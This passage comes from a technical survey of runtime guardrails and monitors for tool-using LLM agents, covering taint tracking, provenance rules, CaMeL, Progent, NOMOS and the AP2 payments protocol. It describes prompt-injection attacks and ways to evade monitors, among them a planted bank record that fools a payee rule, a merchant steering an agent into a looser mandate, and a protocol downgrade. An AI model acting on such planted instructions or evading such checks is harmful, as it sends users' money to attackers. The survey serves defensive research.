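After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses an SMT solver to check whether any continuation of the run could satisfy all the rules. If a rule requires an identity check before the agent opens an order, and the agent opens the order first, no later action can satisfy the rule, so the solver returns "unsat". With open-weight models, Agent-C then discards the call and goes back to the point where the model began writing it. It can't do this with closed models, so it requests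 a new call instead.

Checking possible continuations also allows for requirements that can be met later. For example, if every opened file must be closed, the agent may open a file because it can still close it. If the model tries to finish with the file open, Agent-C ends the session in an error state, which reports the unmet requirement but leaves the file open.

The rule language has no operator for sums or counts. A developer can instead write a function that reads outside data, such as `fits_budget(amount)`, which looks up the week's spending at the bank. Such a function could cover a week or a month, which Dogwood's window can't. It would also need to count payments still in progress, or simultaneous transfers would still pass, as before.

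Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*. "Utility" is the share of tasks completed within the rules.

| Model | Conformance, no guardrail | Conformance, Agent-C | Utility, no guardrail | Utility, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Perfect conformance is again expected, since Agent-C enforces the rules used for scoring. The gains in utility are modest for these two models and larger for the weaker Qwen3-32B, which went from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. Under AgentSpec, a guardrail that also uses rules, it reached 37.4%.

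### Evidence from recorded attacks

Temporal rules can detect an attack only if the history contains the information they check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. This logic expresses statements about data and elapsed time, and Dogwood's operators build on a subset of it. No agent ran during the study, so it shows which runs the rules would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

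The researchers wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. For deletions, the rule is

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a)),

which means that at every point in the run, any destructive action *a* must have an approval somewhere in its past. Keywords in the tools' names determined which actions were risky.

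The replayed runs came from three collections: *AgentDojo*, with GPT-4o as the agent; STAC, 483 attacks, each a series of calls that look harmless until the last one does the damage; and R-Judge, 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful *AgentDojo* attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| *AgentDojo* runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
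| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Detection was much lower on R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve harmful text, such as leaked private details or bad advice, which rules about kinds of action can't detect.

Flagging 29% of legitimate *AgentDojo* runs is too much for a checker that blocks calls, but it might be acceptable for one that selects runs for a person to review. In the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate runs, because both involve paying people.

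The logic contributed little to these figures. None of the *AgentDojo* runs contains an approval, because the user sends only one message, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, as a list of forbidden words would have done. In *τ-bench*, a simulated customer keeps talking to the agent, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything. The same rules could separate approved actions from unapproved ones there, but *τ-bench* has no labelled attacks on which to measure detection.

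None of the three replayed collections records times either, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to try rules with time windows. With a 24-hour window, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours. This shows that the rule works as written, but not how many real attacks it would catch.

The monitor itself seems reliable. On STAC, three other checkers flagged the same number of attacks, and one of them runs an algorithm with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

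A more specific rule did better on the banking tasks. It flags a transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule on payments, it reduced the number of legitimate runs flagged from 11 to 6 out of 25, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. Twenty-five runs is a small sample, but the result also held for the other recorded models. Among 700 legitimate banking runs, the general rule flagged 75 that the specific rule did not.

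This rule depends on a history that an attacker can influence. The researchers added one line to each flagged run, naming the attacker's account in the format of an ordinary bank record. The monitor then treated the account as known in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs and no longer flagged the transfer. They fixed this by accepting a payee only from the result of a lookup that the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule flagged the same number of attacks and legitimate runs as before. It would still accept a false account number from a lookup tool that the attacker controls.

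## Restricting where a value may come from

Suppose the firm's agent is about to pay Supplier A's invoice. The amount is $1,800, the week's total is still under $5,000 and the owner has approved the payment. But the agent copied the account number from an email that a fraudster sent in the supplier's name. The transfer meets every limit on amounts, totals and the order of steps, and the money goes to the fraudster.

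A provenance rule restricts where a value may come from. Yu and colleagues' rule for banking tasks lets the agent send money only to a recipient whom the account holder named in the conversation or who already appears in the account's transaction history. For the firm, the trusted record would be its supplier register. The amount can still come from the invoice.

### Tracing what influenced a call

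To apply such a rule, the checker needs a record of what the agent had read before it made the call. FORGE, a monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues and first circulated as PCAS, keeps this record as an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is an event, and an edge links each event to any later one that may depend on it. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction to send out private data.

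| Event | What happens | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for the summary | |
| v2 | The agent opens the vendor's document | |
| v3 | The file system returns the document | `UntrustedInput(v3)` |
| v4 | The agent opens a sensitive internal file | |
| v5 | The file system returns the file | `SensitiveInput(v5)` |
| v6 | The agent tries to email someone outside the company | `ExternalSend(v6)` |

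The graph also supplies the facts `DependsOn(v6, v3)` and `DependsOn(v6, v5)`, since the agent had read both files before it wrote the email. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones:

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

Deny(x)    :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Two more rules of the same shape as the first pair define `HasSecret`, starting from `SensitiveInput`. FORGE holds the email back while it works out what follows from the facts:

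1. The document v3 is untrusted input, so it is tainted.
2. The email v6 depends on v3, so it is tainted too.
3. By the same two steps, v5 and then v6 carry a secret.
4. The email is an external send, is tainted and carries a secret, so FORGE blocks it.

If the agent had never opened the internal file, step 3 would fail and this policy would not deny the email. The tool and the recipient would be the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the call could not distinguish them.

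The second rule for `Tainted` refers to `Tainted` itself, so it can follow a chain of any length. If the agent saved its notes and a second agent wrote the email from them, the taint would pass through the notes to the email. Datalog always finishes on a finite set of facts, so this recursion can't leave a call waiting forever.

FORGE can't determine which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so it records each output as depending on every message in the model's context. Some of these dependencies may be spurious and cause FORGE to block a harmless call, but omitting a real one could hide an attack.

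FORGE's guarantee relies on three trusted components: the code that intercepts calls, the code that records dependencies, and the monitor that evaluates the rules. Palumbo and colleagues also assume that the policy captures what the user intended, so FORGE will let a harmful email through if the rules permit it.

### Judging each parameter by its own origin

The firm's agent reads invoices that arrive by email, so in FORGE's graph every later transfer is tainted. A rule against tainted payments would stop the agent from paying anyone.

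Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that the checker should judge each parameter separately. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page should determine the body of the email but must not determine its recipient. They prove that a monitor with a single trust setting per tool can't enforce this distinction. The legitimate email has one untrusted parameter, the body, and a hijacked email may also have just one, the recipient. Whether the monitor blocks or allows calls with an untrusted parameter, it treats both emails the same way.

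Palumbo and colleagues wrote a policy of this kind for *AgentDojo*. Its central rule, slightly shortened, is:

```
Deny(x) :- IsSink(x), Tainted(x), DestValue(x, d), not Anchored(d).
```

A sink is a call that sends something out, such as an email or a payment. The rule denies a tainted sink if its destination `d` isn't anchored, meaning it appears neither in the user's request nor in a record the operator maintains. At the firm, the rule allows a transfer to the account in the supplier register, even though the agent has been reading email all morning, but denies a transfer to the account in the fraudster's message.

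The policy needs several more rules to close gaps. If a call has no destination, the rule above has no value to test, so a second rule denies the call. Another requires the user to have asked for that kind of action, so a request to summarize files doesn't authorize deleting them. A request to delete "the largest file" doesn't name a file, so the policy itself finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice. After the agent deletes the right file, a new listing has a new largest file, which the agent could then delete too. A further rule prevents this by denying the deletion if any listing the agent has seen shows a different largest file.

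Someone also has to decide which parameters are destinations and which are content. Fan and colleagues automated this step. On 20 real tools, their software correctly identified a parameter's role 87.1% of the time and a value's origin 77.4% of the time. Those error rates are too high for payments, but a firm with one payment tool can label three parameters by hand.

Palumbo and colleagues compared their policy with a stricter one from FIDES, an earlier system that blocks consequential calls once the agent has read anything untrusted. They ran both policies five times in FORGE with GPT-4o, on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attack cases from a later release of *AgentDojo*. In all four configurations below, the model also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

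| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Plus a filter that removes unneeded tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Plus the FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| Plus the per-parameter policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The per-parameter policy stopped about as many attacks as the FIDES policy, and the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under it. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks was still 21 percentage points lower than with the reminder alone. It finished only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs in which the policy refused a call.

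The remaining 0.9% includes some attacks that FORGE blocked, because *AgentDojo* scores one Slack attack by the calls the agent attempts, whether or not they run. Without those cases the rate is 0.2%. The other attacks only affect text in the agent's final answer, such as a recommendation for a hotel that the attacker wanted promoted, and involve no tool call for FORGE to check.

### CaMeL

An earlier design, CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the planning model altogether. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A "privileged" model sees the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and returns values from it. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of its sources and of who may read it. Before each tool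 call, ordinary code checks those records against a policy. One of their example programs looks roughly like this:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email    = quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the messages. But the instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore also needs provenance rules, and its interpreter records that `email` came from the channel.

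Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs, using a model checker. One of their rules for payments is

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)),

where AG means "at every point of every possible run". No payment may take its recipient or its amount from untrusted data. The firm could adopt only the first half, because its agent reads the amounts from invoices that suppliers send.

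CaMeL blocks attacks very well, but it also reduces the number of tasks completed, by an amount that varies widely. Yu and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation, it lowered task completion by 3 to 32 percentage points depending on the model, and from 84% to 77% in the main configuration. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) adapted the released code to run on *AgentDojo*. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent, a system that writes rules for each task, completed 59 of the 97 and let 24 attacks through. In Fan and colleagues' tests, their per-parameter monitor and CaMeL both stopped every attack on the three strongest models, and the monitor completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks.

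The privileged model has to plan without reading the data, which is presumably harder for weaker models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this will become less of a problem as models get better at planning and writing code. CaMeL's own results vary widely between models, which makes this plausible.

### Rules from the request or from a written policy

FORGE needs a policy before the agent starts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write one for each task from the user's request. The policy lists the tools the task needs and the permitted values of their parameters, and Progent blocks all other tool calls. For a request to email Alice an update, the policy might allow `send_email` only to Alice's address.

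Requests often leave out details that the agent learns while working, so the language model can propose changes to the policy. An SMT solver then compares the old and new policies, much as Cedar's analysis does. A change that only narrows the policy takes effect automatically, and any other change needs approval. Planted text may lead the model to propose a dangerous new permission, but that permission would need approval because it widens the policy. On *AgentDojo*, only 6% of changes needed approval.

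With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on the suite from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when the researchers approved every expansion of the policy automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues warn that an ambiguous request can produce a policy that allows too much.

NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, instead compiles a fixed set of rules from a written policy. They compared it with Progent on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter open-weight model to run the agent in every case and to write Progent's rules.

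| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, automatic rules | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Sixteen attacks got past Progent. Nine of them succeeded in a single task, in which the user writes, "pay the bill, like last month". That request doesn't name the recipient, so a policy derived from it can't specify the correct account, and the policy allows the attacker's account. Three more attacks succeeded in a task that refers to a bill by its file name, and the last four in refund tasks, where the agent has to look up the account in the transaction history.

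The NOMOS rule is the same however the user phrases the request. The transaction history includes someone the account paid last month but not the attacker. In the tasks where Progent failed, the agent running under NOMOS tried to pay the attacker 37 times, and NOMOS blocked every attempt.

The comparison probably favors NOMOS somewhat. Its developers ran both systems and wrote the banking policy, since *AgentDojo* doesn't come with one. They could test only Progent's automatic rules, which a small model wrote. Shi and colleagues found that attack success ranged from 1% to just under 5% depending on which model wrote the rules. The suite also has only 16 ordinary banking tasks, too few to establish that NOMOS completes more of them than Progent. These limitations don't affect the explanation for the nine attacks, because no model can find a payee's account in a sentence that doesn't contain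 it.

A firm could combine the two approaches, because Progent accepts permanent rules that take priority over the ones it generates for each task. A recipient rule like NOMOS's could then apply to every payment, while the generated rules restrict the other tools.

### Payees that the agent finds by reading

The rule that stops the fraudster also stops some legitimate payments. In the task with the bill file, the payee's account number appears only in the file. The user didn't type it and the user's account has never paid it before, so NOMOS blocks the payment, as it blocks one to an attacker, and the bill goes unpaid.

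The restriction reduced task success far more on *AgentDojo*'s Slack tasks, where the agent completed 90.5% of ordinary tasks without any defense. Yu and colleagues first compiled a rule that checked a parameter called `recipient`. Most of the Slack tools it covered have no such parameter, so the rule never blocked anything for those tools. With this rule, attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases and the agent completed 57.1% of ordinary tasks. A stricter version that covered any target, such as a channel, a user or a web address, stopped all the attacks but cut task success to 14.3%.

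An ordinary Slack task might be to summarize an article a colleague linked to and send the summary to the team. To do this, the agent has to open an address it found in a message, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. A rule that accepts only targets the user named would block both the colleague's link and the attacker's, and rewording the rule would not help.

The loss was smaller elsewhere, at 22.5 percentage points on office tasks, 8.3 on banking and 5.0 on travel. The last two could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often legitimate tasks involve targets that the agent discovers by reading. They haven't tested whether this frequency would predict the loss in a new setting, but it is a sensible first thing to check. The firm pays mostly the same suppliers every week, so the rule should rarely interfere with its payments.

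A new supplier is the exception, because the checker can ask the owner about it instead of refusing. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on 30 legitimate requests that were hard to match to a known destination. Their checker allowed 14 when it blocked all doubtful cases and 28 when it referred them to the user. Neither version let an attack through, but the researchers assumed that the user always answers correctly. An owner who sees a familiar supplier's name beside a new account number may well approve it, so she should confirm the number by phone.

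### A trusted source and the wrong payee

Suppose the agent pays Supplier A's invoice to Supplier B. The account number comes from the register, so the provenance rule allows the payment.

Attackers can cause this kind of error too. In 8 of NOMOS's 288 attack cases on the banking tasks, the agent followed a planted instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone already in the transaction history. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases, with payments totaling $41,250. *AgentDojo* doesn't count these cases as successful attacks because the attacker's goal wasn't met, so the table shows 0.0% even though some payments the user never requested went out.

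Ameur and colleagues built 50 test cases in which a value comes from a trusted record but isn't the one the user meant. In one, the user asks the agent to write to her manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check of provenance alone let all 50 through. Their system, IntentFlow, also compares each value with a list of what the user authorized. It blocked all 50 wrong values and allowed all 50 ordinary tasks in the same set. A simpler rule, requiring the value to appear word for word in the request, also blocked the 50 wrong values but refused 16 ordinary tasks, because people write "my manager" rather than an email address.

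The test cases came with lists of what the user had authorized, so the result shows how much such a list helps once someone has it. It provides little evidence about how well software could derive one from a real request.

The firm has an easier problem, because its records already connect each invoice to a supplier. A rule can require the account number to be the one on file for the supplier whose invoice the agent is paying. The tool could also take an invoice number as its only parameter and look up the account and the amount itself. This would prevent the model from writing an account number, though it could still choose the wrong invoice. Ma and Schmid's system applies a similar idea more widely. It gives the model reference numbers in place of sensitive values, and a trusted program fills in the real values after checking the call. On *AgentDojo*, the system let 0.64% of attacks succeed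 and completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks.

Rules about values that the user "named" also depend on how the checker matches text. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, an attacker's instruction led the agent to delete files 1 and 2. NOMOS allowed the deletion because the user's request contained a numbered list, and the checker treated the list numbers as file numbers. A full account number is much less likely to appear in a request by accident.

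The trusted record needs protection as well. Kekatos and colleagues' payee rule failed when a planted line looked like a bank record, and requiring a real lookup fixed that. But if an outsider can get a genuine entry into the transaction history, the lookup will return it and the outsider will become a known payee. The attacks in *AgentDojo* can't create such entries, so NOMOS's results don't measure this risk. Yu and colleagues suggest narrowing the rule, for instance by checking the direction of earlier payments, so that someone who has only sent the firm money doesn't count as a known payee. A supplier register is safer than a payment history if only the owner can add to it, and the agent should not have a tool that edits it.

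## Spending limits signed by the user

The checkers described so far all belong to whoever runs the agent. The firm can rely on its own gateway, but a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent can't see that agent's limits, and neither can the wallet or bank that releases the money. The agent can report that it has permission, but a planted instruction could make it report this falsely.

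Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to give these parties evidence they can check for themselves. The user approves a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or pay, and the agent presents it with each purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. Google donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for passkeys, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

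### Roles and mandates

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles. One company can play several of them.

| Role | Example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | an AI assistant | finds products, drafts mandates and buys |
| Trusted surface | a wallet app, or a fixed part of the assistant's app | shows the user a mandate and obtains her approval |
| Merchant | an online shop | signs the cart and checks that the agent may buy it |
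| Credential provider | a digital wallet | checks that the agent may pay and releases a payment token |
| Merchant payment processor | the shop's card processor | checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes the payment |

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, the credential provider and the processor may use one, but they have to check mandates in ordinary code.

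A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Each has an open and a closed form:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | which shops and items are acceptable | this particular cart |
| Payment mandate | how much the agent may pay, and to whom | this amount, to this shop, from this card |

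A user who is present sees the finished cart and approves both closed mandates. If she will be away, she approves the open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so someone who steals them can't use them without the key. Older descriptions, such as IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, use the first version's terms, "intent mandate" and "cart mandate".

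### One purchase while the user is away

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of sneakers. Suppose the user had typed, "Buy the gold SuperShoe sneakers from Demo Merchant, women's size 9, for up to $200." In outline, the agent drafts this:

```
open checkout mandate
  line_items:         1 x SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's 9
  allowed_merchants:  Demo Merchant

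open payment mandate
  amount_range:       0 to 20000, USD  (in cents)
  allowed_payees:     Demo Merchant
  reference:          hash of the open checkout mandate

both
  the agent's public key
  expiry after one hour
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if anyone alters the data. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The trusted surface shows the user both mandates. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the surface has them signed. She can now leave.
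2. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the sneakers at $199.
3. The agent writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for $199. It puts the hash of the merchant's checkout in both and signs them.
4. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates. It verifies the signatures, confirms that 19,900 is between 0 and 20,000 and that Demo Merchant is on the list of payees, and releases a token for this purchase.
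5. The merchant receives the token and the checkout mandates. It confirms that the hash matches the current cart and that the item and the shop are allowed.
6. The processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and to the open checkout mandate, then takes the payment. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

If the price had risen to $201, the credential provider would have refused to release the token. The wrong shoes would have failed the merchant's check. This check is weaker, because the merchant gains from the sale and the credential provider doesn't see the items. A dishonest merchant could skip it, though the signed records would help the user dispute the charge.

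### The constraints and how verifiers evaluate them

The documentation defines ten kinds of constraint.

| Constraint | It passes if |
|---|---|
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | the merchant is on the list |
| `checkout.line_items` | the cart contains the required quantities of acceptable items and nothing else |
| `payment.amount_range` | the amount is within the range and in the right currency |
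| `payment.allowed_payees` | the payee is on the list |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | the card or account is on the list |
| `payment.allowed_pisps` | the service that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
| `payment.execution_date` | the payment date falls within the window |
| `payment.reference` | the purchase's checkout mandate derives from the open checkout mandate with this hash |
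| `payment.agent_recurrence` | enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number of payments is within the maximum |
| `payment.budget` | this amount plus all earlier amounts under the mandate is at most the maximum |

A purchase must pass every constraint in the mandate. A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognize as failed, much as a deny-by-default system would. But a missing constraint restricts nothing, so a payment mandate that lists no payees does not itself limit who receives the money.

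The agent can hide some list entries for privacy, such as other shops the user would have accepted. Hiding entries can't loosen the limit, because a merchant passes only if its own entry is visible.

The rule for line items is harder to evaluate than it looks. Suppose a mandate asks for one pair of shoes in red or blue and another pair in red, and the cart holds one red pair and one blue. A checker that assigns the red pair to the first request has only the blue pair left for the second, and wrongly refuses the cart. The documentation suggests solving this as a maximum-flow problem, which finds a valid assignment if one exists. Let qᵢ be the quantity that request i needs and cⱼ the number of item j in the cart. The constraint holds if there are whole numbers xᵢⱼ ≥ 0, the units of item j assigned to request i, such that

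Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = qᵢ for every i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = cⱼ for every j,

with xᵢⱼ = 0 wherever item j isn't acceptable for request i. The first equation fills every request, and the second leaves nothing extra in the cart.

The simpler rules can cause the same confusion between dollars and cents as the firm's Cedar rule. The definition of `amount_range` requires a whole number of cents, and the sneaker mandate follows it, but the example beside the definition has a maximum of 100.50. The definition of `budget` gives no unit, so the agent and the credential provider could read the same budget differently.

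The maximum number of payments is also ambiguous. The rule compares it with the "current occurrences" but doesn't specify whether these include the payment under review. If they don't, a maximum of 12 allows 13 payments.

### What the signatures prove

A valid signature on an open mandate proves that the holder of a particular key signed these constraints and that nobody has altered them since. The later signatures prove that the agent named in the mandate chose this purchase and that the merchant offered this cart at this price.

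AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign the mandate with its own key, after its trusted surface has obtained the user's consent. The sneaker mandates specify a key of this kind. The merchant then relies on the company's assurance that the user agreed. The company must keep the key away from the agent, which could otherwise approve its own limits.

Valid signatures do not prove that the constraints match what the user wanted. The shopping agent drafts the constraints from its interpretation of the user's request, and the specification does not cover how it arrives at that interpretation. If the agent misreads "size 9" as "size 8" and the user approves the draft, the signatures are still valid.

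AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every language model as a potential attacker. The agent can draft a bad mandate but can't approve it. The user does that on a trusted surface, and the limits she approves there cap her losses.

The screen helps only if the user notices a wrong limit on it. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, demonstrated an attack in which a user asks for a camera for no more than $50. Part of the shopping agent is supposed to warn her if a draft mandate goes beyond her request, but after a change to its prompt, it accepts deviations that the context seems to justify. A malicious merchant's catalog claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction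 on payees. The trusted surface shows her both terms, described as headroom. With no warning, she approves, and the merchant charges $80 for the camera.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that the surface display the exact maximum, state plainly when the mandate doesn't restrict payees, and reject a maximum above the user's own limit. For that last check, the surface has to get the $50 limit directly from the user, because a figure that comes through the agent may already be wrong.

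### Two tickets close to the stage

In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. She wants to be close to the main stage and spend no more than $1,000.

| Part of the request | Constraint | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets to this concert | `line_items`, with a quantity of 2 and a list of acceptable tickets | whether the seats are together |
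| No more than $1,000 | `amount_range`, with a maximum of 100000 cents | nothing, if she meant the total |
| As soon as they go on sale | none, though a mandate can set a time window | whether the agent acts quickly |
| Close to the main stage | none | which seats count as close |

The price limit translates well. It applies to the final payment, so booking fees count toward the $1,000. The line-item rule prevents the agent from splitting the order to spend $1,000 on each ticket.

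No constraint describes a seat's position, since an acceptable item is only an ID and a title. The agent could list the tickets for sections A and B, and the user could approve that list and the merchant could check it, but the agent would still have decided which seats count as "close". It would also need the ticket IDs before the sale opens, and the box office may not have published them. If the agent instead lists every ticket for the concert, two seats in the back row pass all the checks.

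AP2 lets anyone define a new constraint by giving it a unique name, a data format and an evaluation rule. For concert tickets, a constraint could require a row number of at most 10. A merchant that doesn't support the new constraint must refuse the purchase and can return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which may bring the user back to approve the cart herself. A merchant can also ask for her confirmation if it is unsure it can meet her request. In either case, waiting for the user may take too long if the concert is popular.

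### Using a mandate more than once

An open mandate normally covers one purchase. After presenting it, the agent may not present another until it has a signed receipt rejecting the first attempt. Without this rule, the agent could buy three pairs of sneakers for a user who wanted one.

The specification places this duty on the shopping agent, even though it treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests a safer arrangement where ordinary code controls the agent's signing key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. That code could refuse to sign a second purchase until it receives a rejection for the first. Credential providers, card networks and processors may also refuse duplicates, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

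For repeated payments, a mandate can combine `agent_recurrence`, which sets how often the agent may pay, with `budget`. Enforcing the budget then requires a running total, but the documentation doesn't specify who keeps it. The credential provider seems the natural choice because it checks each payment mandate before releasing a token. It would have to approve each payment and update the total in one step, as with simultaneous transfers at the firm's gateway.

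Tracking gets harder if the mandate allows several ways to pay. The documentation's example of allowed instruments lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system. If a different provider handles each one and counts only its own payments, a $1,000 budget could allow $2,000 in spending. The user can avoid this by restricting the mandate to one card.

A signed budget would solve one of the firm's earlier problems, because the total belongs to the mandate and opening a new chat wouldn't reset it. A $5,000 budget that expires on Friday would stop the third invoice. But a second mandate would start a second budget. The suppliers would also have to turn their invoices into signed checkouts, which small ones are unlikely to do soon.

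### Flaws in the protocol and its code

According to Aviv and colleagues, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) showed that in the first version of AP2 (version 0.1), an attacker could reuse a mandate or attach it to a different transaction. Version 0.2 added defenses, but an agent can lose them if it falls back to version 0.1. In one of Aviv and colleagues' demonstrations, the attacker advertises the protocol under an address that differs from the real one by one character. An agent that compares addresses loosely accepts it and continues under version 0.1.

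In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of a protocol, or finds attacks on it, for any number of simultaneous sessions. They assumed that the attacker controls the network and that the agent may misuse whatever it holds. They found 40 new inconsistencies in four protocols, including ten in AP2. For each one, they added the missing check to the model and proved that this fixed the problem.

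They reproduced two of the AP2 findings in its published code:

- The code compares merchants by ID only if both have one. Otherwise it compares names and websites, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. The documentation's own example of an allowed-merchants list has names and websites but no IDs, although its schema requires them.
- The function that verifies payment mandates can check two links, one to the open checkout mandate and one to the final cart. A developer can leave out the second, and the function then accepts a payment mandate that refers to a different cart.

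These tests don't show that a real payment would go wrong, since other parts of a payment system may catch the error. Tamarin's proofs apply only to the models that people wrote from the specifications. Aviv and colleagues point out that a model limited to the signed documents would miss the camera attack, because the damage occurs before anyone signs.

Their own analysis lists 48 threats to AP2 and rates eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment, before any added safeguards. One concerns `risk_data`, a field that helps decide whether a cardholder must pass an extra identity check. According to the documentation, the trusted surface collects this information, but in the public code the shopping agent fills it in and nothing verifies its source. A thief with a stolen card number could run his own agent and report that the cardholder had already passed the check.

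### Standards and current use

AP2 has little track record so far. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment and had to build their own test system. Google's public code covered only part of the protocol, and its sample agents use mock payment services. By contrast, x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web resources as it requests them, had more than 75 million reported transactions in a recent 30-day period, according to Jiang and colleagues.

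The FIDO Alliance's payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is developing AP2 into a standard alongside Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard built with Google (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines how a user delegates authority to an agent, and Verifiable Intent provides evidence of what the user approved, which a card issuer, network or merchant can check independently. The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent* reports that the framework can also work with other protocols and that Mastercard plans to build it into Agent Pay, its agent payment service.

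The name "Verifiable Intent" is somewhat misleading, because the record shows what the user approved, which may differ from what she wanted. The record should still settle many disputes, such as whether she set a limit of $50 or $80.

Card companies are also trying to make the competing protocols work together, as McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*. In October 2026, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, was developing a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer had authorized an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely exchange that information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

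## Translating a written policy into formal rules

A mandate to buy a pair of sneakers needs only a few constraints, which a user can read in a minute. Most organizations keep their rules in longer documents written for staff. Autoformalization, the use of a language model to translate ordinary language into formal statements, can turn such a document into rules for a checker. A model can produce hundreds of rules from one document, and much of the effort then goes into finding the incorrect ones.

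### The steps

Suppose the firm's written policy reads: "Pay only suppliers in the register. Payments over $2,000 need the owner's approval, except rent. Don't spend more than $5,000 a week." Systems differ in the details, but a full translation has six steps:

1. Split the document into clauses.
2. Fix a vocabulary, the list of facts that rules may mention, such as `on_register`, `owner_approved` and `spent`.
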